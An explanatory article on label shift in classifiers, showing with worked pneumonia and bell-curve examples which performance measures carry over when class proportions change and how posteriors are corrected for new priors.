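# Does a classifier transfer to a new dataset when the class-conditional distributions match but the marginals differ?

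## What does it mean for the classes to match while the marginals differ?

A classifier is a rule that takes a description of a case, such as a patient's symptoms, and returns a class, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", often with a probability. Its makers fit it to examples whose classes they know, then apply it to cases whose classes they don't. The usual guarantees of accuracy assume that both sets of cases come from the same population. In practice they often come from different populations, and Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues recommend the name "dataset shift" for any such difference in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (2012).

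When the class-conditional distributions match but the marginals differ, the cases within each class look just as they did before, but the overall mix of cases has changed, usually because one class has become rarer or more common. This form of dataset shift is unusually tractable, and Tasche (2023), in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, dates research on recovering the new class proportions to 1966 at the latest. Whether a classifier that worked on the old mix will work on the new one depends on what exactly has changed and on what one means by "work".

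### A disease and its symptoms

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) starts with the example of a pneumonia detector. A team trains it in August on the previous year's chest X-rays, and 0.1% of those patients have pneumonia. In January the unchanged detector flags 5% of the week's patients, so the incoming X-rays must be different. The team then needs to know whether the detector is still accurate and how many patients actually have pneumonia.

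The quantities involved are easier to see if a single yes-or-no symptom, a cough, replaces the X-ray. Write x for the input (cough or no cough) and y for the class (1 for pneumonia, 0 for no pneumonia). The source is the distribution behind the training data, p, and the target is the distribution on which the clinic uses the classifier, q. Suppose that in the source 1% of patients have pneumonia, that 80% of pneumonia patients cough, and that 10% of the other patients cough too. (These numbers are invented.)

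The class prior, p(y), is the share of each class in the population, here 1% and 99%. With two classes, the prior of the positive class is also called the prevalence. The class-conditional distribution, p(x|y), is the distribution of inputs within one class, which for pneumonia is 80% cough and 20% no cough. The marginal, p(x), is the distribution of inputs regardless of class, here the share of all patients who cough. The posterior, p(y|x), is the probability of a class given the input, here the chance that a coughing patient has pneumonia. A classifier that outputs probabilities estimates the posterior.

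All four are pieces of the joint distribution p(x,y), the share of patients with each combination of symptom and class, which factorises in two ways:

p(x,y) = p(y) · p(x|y) = p(x) · p(y|x)

The first product gives the share of the clinic's patients who have pneumonia and a cough, 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.8%. Patients who cough but don't have pneumonia make up 0.99 × 0.1 = 9.9%. The marginal probability of a cough is therefore 10.7%, and the posterior probability of pneumonia given a cough is 0.8/10.7, or about 7.5%. The second product, 10.7% × 7.5%, gives the same 0.8%.

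The classes match when q(x|y) = p(x|y) for every class and every input. This condition is demanding when x has many parts. For example, if the share of pneumonia patients with a cough and the share with a fever each stayed the same but the share with both symptoms rose, the pneumonia class would not match. The condition applies to populations, so two finite samples can differ a little by chance without violating it.

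### Label shift, covariate shift and concept shift

Under label shift, the priors change while every class-conditional distribution stays fixed. For example, an outbreak produces more pneumonia patients, but they cough as often as pneumonia patients did before. Under covariate shift, the marginal of the inputs changes while the posterior stays fixed. For example, a clinic takes on older patients, but a patient of a given age and medical history runs the same risk as before. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) defines concept shift as a change in the posterior while the marginal stays fixed. The survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a patchy pattern on chest X-rays that radiologists would once have labelled bacterial pneumonia and after 2020 might label COVID-19 pneumonia.

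Label shift is also called "prior probability shift", "target shift", "prevalence shift" and "global drift", and the definitions sometimes differ in substance. Moreno-Torres and colleagues apply the term only to problems where the class causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. For these problems, they also define concept shift differently, as a change in the class-conditional distributions with the priors fixed. Tasche's definition of label shift requires only that the class-conditional distributions be equal, regardless of causation. That is enough for the mathematics, but causation matters a good deal in judging whether to expect the distributions to be equal.

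How drastic a change looks depends on which factorisation one starts from. Suppose the prevalence of pneumonia in the clinic rises from 1% to 20%, while the share of patients who cough stays at 80% among those with pneumonia and 10% among those without. The overall share who cough is now 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 24%, and the chance that a coughing patient has pneumonia is 16/24, or 67%. Only the prior has changed in the factorisation by class, but both the marginal and the posterior have changed substantially in the factorisation by input. *Distribution-Based Categorization of Classifier Transfer Learning* (Sousa, Alexandre and colleagues, 2017) sorts problems by the marginal and the posterior alone, so this outbreak would fall into its category of "complete shift", which is a poor description because only the prevalence changed.

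Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, loosely describe prevalence as changing while the "decision boundary" P(Y|X) is intact. Under label shift, the classifier's cut-off stays the same, but the true posterior P(Y|X) generally changes.

*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, points out that label shift and covariate shift can hold together when the input determines the class with certainty. If the posterior and the class-conditional distributions both stay fixed, Bayes' rule forces q(x)/p(x) to equal q(y)/p(y) for every class y that can produce the input x. If there are two classes and both can produce x, the ratio q(y)/p(y) must be the same for both. Since the priors sum to one, that ratio is 1 and the priors haven't changed. Patients cough with and without pneumonia,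 so a change in its prevalence rules out covariate shift as long as the class-conditional distributions match.

### Where a difference in marginals can come from

The marginal is a sum over classes. This is the law of total probability, and it holds in the source and in the target alike:

p(x) = Σ p(y) · p(x|y)  and  q(x) = Σ q(y) · q(x|y)

If all the priors and class-conditional distributions match, then each term of the sum for q(x) equals the corresponding term for p(x), so the marginals match too. Therefore, if the marginals differ, at least one prior or class-conditional distribution must differ.

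It makes more sense to count a class that is missing from the training data as unmatched than to treat its appearance in the target as a change of prior from zero to a positive value. The source has no class-conditional distribution for that class, so there is nothing for the target to match. Lipton and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that every class in the target has a positive source prior.

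For two matched classes the difference in marginals has a simple form:

q(x) − p(x) = [q(1) − p(1)] · [p(x|1) − p(x|0)]

In the clinic this is 0.19 × 0.7, or 13.3 percentage points, which raises the share of coughing patients from 10.7% to 24%. A change of prior leaves the marginal unchanged only if the two classes have the same distribution of inputs, in which case no classifier could tell them apart. Equal marginals are weaker evidence that nothing has changed when the class-conditional distributions might differ. The same Dive into Deep Learning chapter describes a hypothetical world in which every cat becomes a "dog" and every dog a "cat". The photographs are the same, but the classifier is now wrong wherever it used to be right.

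Nor does the size of the difference identify its cause. Say the clinic knows its August figures in full but, for January, knows only that 24% of patients cough. At least three stories fit:

| What happened | Prevalence | Pneumonia patients who cough | Other patients who cough | Coughing patients with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August, for comparison | 1% | 80% | 10% | 7.5% |
| Label shift: an outbreak of pneumonia | 20% | 80% | 10% | 67% |
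| Covariate shift: more coughing, same risk given a cough | 2% | 91% | 23% | 7.5% |
| A cold goes round among patients without pneumonia | 1% | 80% | 23% | 3.3% |

The estimated prevalence varies by a factor of twenty on identical January data. In the covariate-shift row, both classes have changed internally. When classes overlap, covariate shift is therefore one way for them to fail to match, not a third source of a difference in marginals. Tasche states more generally that, under his assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift when the target sample has no labels, so the analyst has to assume what stayed fixed.

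"The classes match" can mean that all the classes match or only the class of interest does. If all of them match, the marginals can differ only because the priors differ, and the consequences can be calculated. Often, though, people mean only the class they are looking for. Pneumonia may well look the same in every hospital, while "no pneumonia" is a catch-all background class whose contents vary from place to place. Dive into Deep Learning describes a startup that developed a blood test for a disease of older men and took its healthy samples from university students. Even if its patients were typical of the sick, its healthy samples did not resemble the healthy people who would take the test, and adjusting the prevalence would not correct that mismatch.

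### What "transfer" can mean

Even with every class matched, "the classifier still works" is ambiguous. It could mean any of these:

- The ranking of cases is as good as before. Pneumonia patients get higher scores than other patients as reliably as they did in the source. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a random positive scores above a random negative.
- The error rates within each class are the same. The classifier flags the same share of pneumonia patients (its sensitivity) and clears the same share of the others (its specificity).
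- Overall accuracy, the share of all patients whom the classifier puts in the right class, is the same.
- Precision is the same: of the patients whom the classifier flags, as large a share really have pneumonia.
- The probabilities are correct, so that among patients to whom the classifier gives a 10% chance of pneumonia, 10% have it. This is calibration.
- The decision rule is still the best available, meaning that no other rule using the same inputs would do better on the target, by whatever count or cost of errors the user cares about.

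Which of these properties matters depends on the user. A hospital with few beds needs the ranking to decide whom to admit. A screening programme that is accountable for missed cases needs the sensitivity to stay the same on the new dataset, and a doctor interpreting a single positive result needs to know the precision.

The answer differs between items on the list because they depend on different parts of the joint distribution. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) separates discrimination from calibration. Discrimination, which covers ranking, sensitivity and specificity, depends on the distribution of the inputs given the class. Calibration depends on the distribution of the class given the inputs. Label shift keeps the first distribution fixed and changes the second, so a single answer about transfer is unlikely to be right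 for both. The last item on the list is different because it compares the classifier with alternatives. A classifier could keep the same error rates within each class and still be the wrong one to use, if the new class proportions favour a different cut-off.

### Two overlapping bell curves

The standard illustration uses a graded measurement, with a normal distribution for each class, because a yes-or-no symptom is too coarse to show rankings or cut-offs. Moreno-Torres and colleagues centre their two classes on −1.5 and 1.5 and raise the share of positives from 50% to 80%. Van Amsterdam simulates a diagnosis with negatives centred on 0 and positives on 1, at prevalences of 20% for screening, a third for general practice and 50% for a hospital.

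A more extreme example shows the effects more clearly. Let x be a single number, such as the level of some substance in the blood. Negatives follow N(0,1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and positives follow N(2,1), the same curve moved two units to the right. The curves cross at x = 1, a value equally likely under either class-conditional distribution. In the source, 50% of cases are positive. This proportion is artificial but common. Lemberger and Panico (2020) note in *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* that stratified sampling, which draws equally many examples from each class, produces this kind of mismatch between training data and population. In the target, 1% of cases are positive, as might happen when a test built on equal numbers of sick and healthy volunteers is used for general screening.

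The marginals are then

source: p(x) = 0.5 · N(0,1) + 0.5 · N(2,1)

target: q(x) = 0.99 · N(0,1) + 0.01 · N(2,1)

where each N stands for the density of that curve at x. The source marginal is a broad hump with its mean at 1. The target marginal has its mean at 0.02 and is hard to tell by eye from the negatives alone. Both classes match by construction and no class is new, so the whole of that difference comes from the priors.

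## What does an unchanged classifier keep, and what does it lose?

In the bell-curve example, the best classifier for the balanced source flags every case with x above 1. If a team applies it unchanged to the target, where only 1% of cases are positive, its true positive rate and false positive rate stay exactly the same, by a short lemma.

### Error rates and rankings carry over

Let f be any fixed function of the input, such as a predicted class, a probability or a raw score. Under label shift, f(x) has the same distribution within each class in the target as in the source. Lipton and colleagues prove this in one line for predicted classes, and the argument works for any output. For a set A of possible outputs,

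q(f(x) ∈ A | y) = Σ q(x|y) = Σ p(x|y) = p(f(x) ∈ A | y)

where both sums run over the inputs x for which f(x) is in A (integrals replace the sums when x is continuous). The first and last steps only add up the inputs that lead to an output in A. The middle step is the label-shift assumption.

The lemma holds whether or not f is accurate, but f must stay the same function. The lemma therefore doesn't apply if f is retrained on the target. It also doesn't apply to a rule like "flag the highest 5% of this week's scores", because the result for one patient depends on which other patients came in.

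If f is the decision to flag, the lemma applies to the true positive rate (sensitivity) and the false positive rate (one minus specificity), so neither depends on how common positives are. In the example, the true positive rate is the share of N(2,1) above 1, or 84.1%, and the false positive rate is the share of N(0,1) above 1, or 15.9%.

The same is true at every other cut-off, so the whole ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the cut-off moves, is the same on both datasets. So is the area under it, the AUROC. Here the difference between a random positive and a random negative follows N(2,2), which is above zero 92.1% of the time, so the AUROC is 92.1%. This result is exact if the class-conditional distributions match, though researchers dispute how often real classes stay fixed enough for it to apply.

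When the class-conditional distributions match, a classifier's population ROC curve is exactly the same on both datasets. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, notes that curves drawn from finite samples will still vary. If 1% of target cases are positive, a sample of 1,000 contains about 10 positives, so a true positive rate measured on it has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. A ROC curve that looks worse on such a sample is weak evidence that the class-conditional distributions have changed.

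Williams also applies the argument to the class proportions in the training data. By Bayes' rule, the log posterior odds equal the log of the likelihood ratio, p(x|1)/p(x|0), plus the log prior odds in training. Changing the training prior therefore adds the same constant to every case's log odds and does not change the ranking. This assumes that the classifier has learned the true posterior. A model trained on only a few positives may well estimate the likelihood ratio badly, which will make its ranking worse for reasons unrelated to label shift.

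### Precision and calibration do not

Precision mixes the two classes, so it depends on how many there are of each. Williams writes it in terms of r, the number of positives per negative:

precision = TPR / (TPR + FPR/r)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Equivalently, the ratio of correct flags to false alarms is r times TPR/FPR. In the example TPR/FPR is 5.3, which gives a precision of 84.1% when the classes are equally common. Among 10,000 target cases there are 100 positives and 9,900 negatives. The classifier flags 84 of the positives and about 1,571 of the negatives, so its precision is 84/1,655, or 5.1%. As long as the false positive rate is above zero, precision falls towards zero as positives disappear.

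Even a very specific classifier loses precision as positives become rarer. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) plots precision against prevalence for a hypothetical classifier with a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. By the formula above, its precision is 99.8% when half the cases are positive, 86% when 1% are, and 38% when 0.1% are.

The formula also works well on simulated data. Williams trained a logistic regression on two normally distributed classes and measured its precision at each level of recall (another name for the true positive rate) on 5,000 positives and 5,000 negatives. He then used the formula to predict the precision-recall curve for a test set with only 500 positives, and the prediction agreed well with the measured curve. Because precision changes with the prior, so do summaries built on it, such as the F-measure and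 the area under the precision-recall curve.

A classifier can reduce its own precision. Stucchio describes a fraud detector that worked so well that most of the fraudsters gave up. In his deliberately rounded numbers, fraud fell from 10% of transactions to 1%. The detector still flagged 50% of fraudulent transactions and 5.5% of legitimate ones, but its precision dropped from 50% to 8%.

AUROC has the same probabilistic meaning at every prevalence, so it does not seem to be misleading when positives are rare. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) makes this argument against the claim that AUROC is "optimistic" in that setting, and lists twenty works that make the claim. In *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), two cohorts have the same score distribution within each class, but one has nineteen times as many negatives. The AUROC is 0.934 in both, while precision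 is 94.4% in the cohort with fewer negatives and 47.2% in the other. A user who wants to know how far to trust a flag needs the precision.

At 1% prevalence, a flag in the bell-curve example still raises the chance that a case is positive from 1% to 5.1%. An unflagged case is also more likely to be negative on the target (99.8%) than on the source (84.1%).

Calibration fails because the posterior changes. The posterior odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, and label shift leaves the likelihood ratio alone. It therefore multiplies the posterior odds of every case by the same factor, the change in prior odds:

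ω = [q(1)/q(0)] / [p(1)/p(0)]

If the target prior is known, this factor can also be used to correct the probabilities. In the example, the prior odds go from 1 to 1/99, so ω is 1/99. At x = 2 the likelihood ratio is e², or 7.4, so a classifier that was perfectly calibrated on the source gives a probability of 88%. On the target, only 6.9% of such cases are positive. Any change in the prior makes every probability except 0 and 1 incorrect.

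Milder shifts also damage calibration. In *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulate a balanced source and a target in which 80% of cases belong to class 1. They look at target cases to which the source posterior assigns a 40% to 60% probability of class 1. If the classifier were still calibrated, about half of these cases would belong to class 1. With ω = 4, the true probability is between 73% and 86%, depending on where in the range a case lies.

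### Accuracy can go either way

The total error is the error within each class weighted by the class's prior. For two classes, with π for the prevalence,

error(π) = π · (1 − TPR) + (1 − π) · FPR

By the lemma, both rates stay the same, so an unchanged classifier's overall error rate is a linear function of the prevalence. The slope is the rate of missed positives minus the false positive rate. Accuracy falls if the class with the higher error rate becomes more common, and rises if that class becomes rarer.

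In the example both error rates are 15.9%, so the slope is zero and accuracy stays at 84.1%. A cut-off of 2 would miss half the positives and flag 2.3% of the negatives, giving an accuracy of 73.9% on the source and 97.2% on the target. Accuracy is higher on the target because positives, which the classifier often misses, are rarer there, not because it separates the classes any better.

| Rule "flag if x is above 1" | Source (50% positive) | Target (1% positive) |
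|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| False positive rate | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| AUROC of x | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| Accuracy | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Precision | 84.1% | 5.1% |
| Unflagged cases that are negative | 84.1% | 99.8% |
| Cases at x = 2 that are positive | 88% | 6.9% |
| For comparison: accuracy of never flagging anyone | 50% | 99% |

The classifier's accuracy stays stable, but in the last row a rule that ignores the input makes far fewer mistakes than the classifier.

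### Which decisions become wrong

On the source, the classifier flags a case when its posterior odds are above 1. On the target, the same case has posterior odds ω times as large, where ω is the target prior odds divided by the source prior odds. The rule with the fewest errors on the target therefore flags a case when its source posterior odds are above 1/ω. The two rules disagree about exactly the cases whose source posterior odds lie between 1 and 1/ω. If positives have become rarer, the old rule flags these cases when it shouldn't. If positives have become more common, 1/ω is below 1, and the old rule fails to flag these cases when it should.

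In the example, the band runs from source odds of 1 to 99, or source posteriors of 0.5 to 0.99. The likelihood ratio at x is e^(2x−2), so the best cut-off on x moves from 1 to 1 + ½ ln 99, or about 3.30. About 16% of target cases fall between the two cut-offs, and 95% of those are negative. Moving the cut-off reduces the error from 15.9% to about 0.95%.

That improvement is less useful than it sounds. Among 10,000 target cases, the old rule makes 1,587 mistakes, never flagging anyone makes 100, and the best cut-off makes 95 but finds only 10 of the 100 positives. No screening programme would use that cut-off, because minimising the number of errors treats a missed disease as no worse than a false alarm. If a miss is instead 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best rule flags every case whose target odds are above 1/99, which puts the cut-off back at x = 1. The old cut-off is therefore exactly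 right for a user who weighs errors this way, though only by coincidence.

With unequal costs, the band runs from t to t/ω, where t is the odds at which the expected costs of flagging and not flagging are equal. Stucchio gives a medical example in which doctors should treat anyone with a risk above 5.26%, and an outbreak raises the prevalence from 1% to 10%. Each patient's odds rise elevenfold, so a patient at the old cut-off now has a risk of nearly 40%. Patients whose risk on the old scale was between 0.5% and 5.26% should now be treated, but the old cut-off excludes them all.

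The old rule stays optimal only if no target cases fall strictly inside the band. This always holds when the classes don't overlap, since every source posterior is then 0 or 1. It can also hold by chance when the input takes few values. In the clinic from the first section, where cough is the only symptom, the source posterior is 7.5% for coughing patients and 0.2% for the rest, so the rule with the fewest errors is never to diagnose pneumonia. If the prevalence rises from 1% to 10%, the band covers source posteriors from 8.3% to 50%. No patients fall inside it, so the old rule is still the best. At 20% prevalence, the band starts at 3.9% and includes the coughing patients, so the rule should change.

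A graded measurement usually leaves no such gaps. *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) notes that when the likelihood ratio has a continuous distribution, the lowest-error rule is unique, except on cases with total probability zero. An old rule that disagrees with it on a band of cases with positive probability therefore has a strictly higher error.

Real classifiers don't output the true posterior, but a version of the band applies to them too. Podkopaev and Ramdas show that the reweighting that holds for single inputs also holds for groups of cases whose scores fall in the same range. So if a classifier's probabilities are calibrated on the source, the best rule that uses only its score changes the decisions that fall in the band. If they aren't calibrated, the user can't locate the band from the reported probabilities.

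### Constant error is not optimality

The rule "flag if x is above 1" has the same error rate in both classes, so its total error is the same at every prevalence. In the example, it is also the minimax rule, which means that no other rule has a smaller worst-case total error across all priors. *Design of Data-Driven Mathematical Laws for Optimal Statistical Classification Systems* (2016) calls a minimax rule of this kind an "equalizer rule".

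The cut-off at x = 1 is minimax because its error is 15.9% in both classes and it is the best possible rule for a balanced population. Constant error alone isn't enough, since tossing a fair coin gives an error of 50% at every prevalence. A rule with an error below 15.9% in both classes would beat the cut-off at a prevalence of 50%, which is impossible. Every other rule therefore has an error of at least 15.9% in one class or the other, and a new population could consist almost entirely of that class.

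The guarantee concerns the worst prior, however, and the actual prior may be much kinder. The best achievable error at each prevalence is:

| Prevalence | Error with cut-off 1 | Lowest achievable error | Best cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 1.00 |
| 20% | 15.9% | 11.2% | 1.69 |
| 10% | 15.9% | 7.0% | 2.10 |
| 1% | 15.9% | 0.95% | 3.30 |

Below a prevalence of 15.9%, never flagging anyone beats the minimax rule. Each fixed rule's error is a straight line when plotted against prevalence, and the lowest achievable error at each prevalence is the minimum of all these lines, which forms a concave curve. *Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs* (2012) describes how the line of a rule that is optimal at one prevalence is tangent to the curve there. The line can't go below the curve anywhere else. In the example, the minimax rule's line is horizontal, so its error is the same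 at every prevalence, and it touches the curve at its peak. The peak is at the "least favourable" prior, the prevalence at which the lowest achievable error is highest.

A classifier trained at a different prevalence has a sloping line. If 20% of the source cases were positive, for example, its cut-off would be 1.69, and its error would range from 4.5% in a population with no positives to 38% in one with only positives. A team with no idea of the target prior might reasonably prefer the flat line, and so might a team that cares most about the class with the worst results, but a team that has some idea of the prior gives up accuracy by ignoring it. Choi and Seo (2025), in *Deep Minimax Classifiers for Imbalanced Datasets*, try to improve results for the worst class with neural networks, alternately training for an assumed prior and shifting that prior towards the class with the most errors.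 They point out that the expected squared error in measuring a class's error rate is inversely proportional to the number of examples, so the rare classes are the hardest to balance.

### Sets of possible classes

Some classifiers return a set of classes, such as "pneumonia or bronchitis", that is guaranteed to contain the true class in, say, 90% of cases. This percentage is called the coverage. The standard method, conformal prediction, scores how badly each candidate class fits an input. It picks a cut-off so that about 90% of the true classes in a labelled calibration set score at or below it. For a new input, it returns every class that scores at or below the cut-off.

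With one cut-off for all classes, coverage is 90% on average but can differ between classes. Overall coverage, like accuracy, is an average weighted by class frequency. If sets cover 99% of negatives and 81% of positives, overall coverage is 90% on a balanced source, 82.8% on a target with 90% positives, and 98.8% on a target with 1% positives.

Podkopaev and Ramdas found such a loss in a simulation with three classes and on a dataset of wine ratings. *Powerful batch conformal prediction for classification* (2024) describes a more extreme test with photographs, in which 60% of the calibration images were dogs and the test batches contained only birds and cats. Sets calibrated on all the classes together could miss the intended coverage by a wide margin. The loss can also be small. Podkopaev and Ramdas expect little of it when the classes are almost perfectly separable. In *The Label Complexity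 of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) simulated label shift with 10 and 60 classes and found that sets with a single cut-off still covered 88.7% to 89.9% of cases.

The lemma suggests calibrating a separate cut-off for each class. The scores of true class-c cases have the same distribution in the target as in the source, so the coverage within class c carries over. If every class has 90% coverage, so does any mixture of them. The guarantee holds in finite samples. With n calibration examples of a class and no tied scores, the coverage for that class is between 90% and 90% plus 1/(n+1), averaged over random draws of the calibration set. In the simulation by Han and colleagues, prediction sets built this way covered between 90.0% and 90.2% of cases overall and at least 88.7% in the worst class. On the same data, a correction designed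 for covariate shift did worse than no correction, with coverage between 79.9% and 86.5% in the worst class.

If a class has fewer than nine calibration examples, calibrating by class can give a 90% guarantee only by including that class in every set. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns that the sets will be very large unless every class has many examples. Calibrating by class also protects against every possible change of prior, which is more than most users need. The method in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) adjusts for the particular shift and produces smaller sets.

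### When the inputs within a class shift too

All of these guarantees require the distribution of inputs within each class to stay the same. Han and colleagues study the case where this distribution may change in any way, and the user has labelled source data and unlimited unlabelled target data. They prove that no method can then guarantee coverage in every class without sometimes returning sets that are larger than necessary.

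The proof compares two possible targets with identical inputs. In the first, a class occurs only in region B, where it fits the inputs well. In the second, it also occurs in region A, where it fits them badly. A method without target labels can't distinguish the two, however much unlabelled data it has, so it must return the same prediction sets for both. To reach the required coverage in the second target, it has to include the class for many inputs in A, and all of those inclusions are unnecessary in the first. For example, if A holds 10% of all inputs and, in the second target, half of the class's cases, then 90% coverage requires including the class for at least 80% of the inputs in A.

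Their experiments on real shifts show that the result can be unpredictable. When a classifier was calibrated on clip art and applied to photographs of 65 kinds of object, a single cut-off covered 98.1% of cases overall but only 19.2% in the worst class. Separate cut-offs raised coverage in the worst class to 86.4% but doubled the average size of the prediction sets. In a test on recognising human actions with a different sensor, coverage was about 50% overall and almost zero in the worst class, whichever way the researchers calibrated. These experiments don't establish what kind of shift occurred, so they illustrate the theorem but don't test it.

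The solution is to label some target cases. For 60 classes, 90% coverage and 95% confidence that every class reaches that coverage, Han and colleagues calculate that a user needs at least 74 labelled cases of each class before the method can exclude any class from a prediction set. If a class makes up only 1% of cases, the user would have to label about 7,400 randomly chosen cases to find 74 from that class.

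## How is a classifier corrected when the new class proportions are known?

A clinic may know from public-health records that 1% of its patients have a disease. If the class-conditional distributions match, this number is enough for the clinic to convert source posteriors into target posteriors without retraining the classifier or labelling any patients.

### The correction formula

By Bayes' rule, the target posterior is

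q(y|x) = q(y) · q(x|y) / q(x)

Under label shift q(x|y) equals p(x|y), and Bayes' rule on the source gives p(x|y) = p(y|x) · p(x) / p(y). Substituting this into the first equation gives

q(y|x) = [p(x)/q(x)] · w(y) · p(y|x)

where w(y) = q(y)/p(y) is the class weight, the ratio of a class's target prior to its source prior. The factor p(x)/q(x) would be hard to estimate, but it is the same for every class. Since the target posteriors must sum to one, the factor has to be one over the sum of the remaining terms, so

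q(y|x) = w(y) · p(y|x) / Σ w(k) · p(k|x)

with the sum running over all classes k. The user multiplies each source posterior by its class weight and divides by the total.

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derive the formula this way and describe it as well known. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proves the two-class version. He notes that there are too few equations to recover the two class-conditional densities at x separately, but that the proof needs only their ratio.

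In the bell-curve example, the class weights are 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 for positives and 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 for negatives. At x = 2, the source posterior is 0.88 for positive and 0.12 for negative. Multiplying these by the weights gives 0.0176 and 0.236, and dividing the first by their sum gives 0.069, the 6.9% from the previous section.

With two classes, the correction is simpler on the log-odds scale:

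log [q(1|x)/q(0|x)] = log [p(1|x)/p(0|x)] + log ω

Here ω = w(1)/w(0) is the change in prior odds from the previous section. Adding log ω to every case's log-odds does not change their ranking. At x = 2 the source log-odds are 2 and log ω is −4.6, so the target log-odds are −2.6, which is again a probability of about 7%.

Saerens and colleagues tested the correction on artificial data with two normally distributed classes and twenty features. They trained a small neural network on 500 cases of each class and applied it to test sets in which between 10% and 90% of cases belonged to the first class. They built these test sets by sampling within each class, so the class-conditional distributions matched those in the training data. When the first class made up 10% of cases, the unadjusted network classified 90.1% correctly, barely more than the 90% it would have got by always choosing the more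 common class. Correcting its outputs with the true priors raised this to 94.0%. When the first class made up between 40% and 60% of cases, the correction improved accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points.

### More than two classes

With several classes, the correction multiplies the odds between any two classes i and j by a constant, w(i)/w(j). Suppose pneumonia rises from 10% to 30% of a clinic's patients, bronchitis stays at 20%, and the share with neither falls from 70% to 50%. The weights are 3, 1 and 0.71. If the classifier gave a patient a 30% chance of pneumonia, 50% of bronchitis and 20% of neither, the corrected chances are 58%, 32% and 9%. The odds of pneumonia against bronchitis have tripled, so pneumonia is now the most likely diagnosis. The probability of bronchitis has fallen even though bronchitis is as common as before.

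The correction can also change how patients rank on a single class, which can't happen with two classes. For example, if one patient has a 50% chance of bronchitis and a 50% chance of pneumonia, and another has a 40% chance of bronchitis and a 60% chance of neither, the correction changes their chances of bronchitis to 25% and 48%. The uncorrected bronchitis score still has the same AUROC for separating bronchitis patients from pneumonia patients, or from patients with neither disease, but it is no longer the best score for picking out bronchitis in the new mix of patients.

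### Unequal costs

Costs enter after the correction. If correct decisions cost nothing, flagging a case has the lower expected cost when the target posterior is above

t = C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(miss)]

Elkan gives a general version in which correct decisions can have costs too. Written in terms of the likelihood ratio, the rule is to flag a case when

p(x|1)/p(x|0) > [C(false alarm)/C(miss)] · [q(0)/q(1)]

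*Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (Alsulaimawi, 2026) builds a method on this inequality. The likelihood ratio on the left does not depend on the costs or the priors, so changing either moves only the threshold. Doubling the cost of a miss has the same effect on the rule as doubling the prior odds.

For example, if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold on the target posterior is 1/21, or 4.8%. The threshold on the likelihood ratio is 99/20, or 4.95, which puts the cut-off at x = 1.80. A patient at x = 2 is above the cut-off and needs a follow-up test, even though they are 93% likely to be healthy.

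When costs differ from case to case, the threshold must differ too. Elkan describes a bank that gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent transaction and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. Approving a fraudulent transaction loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 transaction if the probability of fraud is above 15.5%, and a $1,000 transaction if it is above 3.8%. When the rate of fraud changes, the bank can correct each probability and keep the same threshold for each amount.

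### When the classifier only approximates the posterior

The formula is exact for true posteriors, but a trained classifier only estimates them. Standard training losses such as cross-entropy have their lowest expected value when the output equals the true posterior. The estimates can still be inaccurate if the model is too simple or has too little training data.

A two-class classifier that is calibrated on the source is also calibrated on the target after the correction, even if it ignores useful inputs, because the reweighting also holds for groups of cases with the same score. With more classes, the whole list of probabilities has to be calibrated, because the formula uses all of them.

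If a classifier's scores are miscalibrated, the corrected scores will be too. Suppose an overconfident classifier gives 95% at x = 2, where the true source posterior is 88%. The formula turns this into 16% instead of 7%. The odds are 2.6 times too high both before and after the correction, but the probability is only slightly too high on the source and more than double the correct value on the target. An output of exactly 0 or 1 does not change, however much the prior does.

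Naive Bayes, for example, treats the features as independent within each class, and tends to rank cases correctly but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. Elkan suggests choosing the cut-off for such a classifier empirically instead of relying on its probabilities.

### Logistic regression and the intercept

Logistic regression models the log-odds as a constant, the intercept, plus a sum of the inputs weighted by slopes. If this model is correct, label shift adds log ω to the intercept and does not change the slopes. The bell-curve example fits the model exactly, with log-odds of 2x − 2 on the source and 2x − 6.6 on the target.

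Epidemiologists have long relied on this result. In a case-control study, they recruit people with a disease (cases) and people without it (controls) separately, often in equal numbers, because a random sample would contain too few cases. Anderson showed in 1972 that ordinary logistic regression gives the right slopes for such data when the inputs are discrete (recounted in Breslow, Robins and Wellner, 2000, *On the semi-parametric efficiency of logistic regression under case-control sampling*). *Logistic Disease Incidence Models and Case-Control Studies* (Prentice and Pyke, 1979) extended the result to inputs of any kind. Researchers can analyse a case-control study as if they had sampled at random, and the odds ratios and their standard errors will be valid in large samples.

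The intercept is the exception because the researchers chose the share of cases. Their data therefore contain no information about the prevalence, and they need an outside figure for it to turn the fitted model into absolute risks. If they know the probabilities of sampling a case and a control, they can correct the intercept by subtracting the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second.

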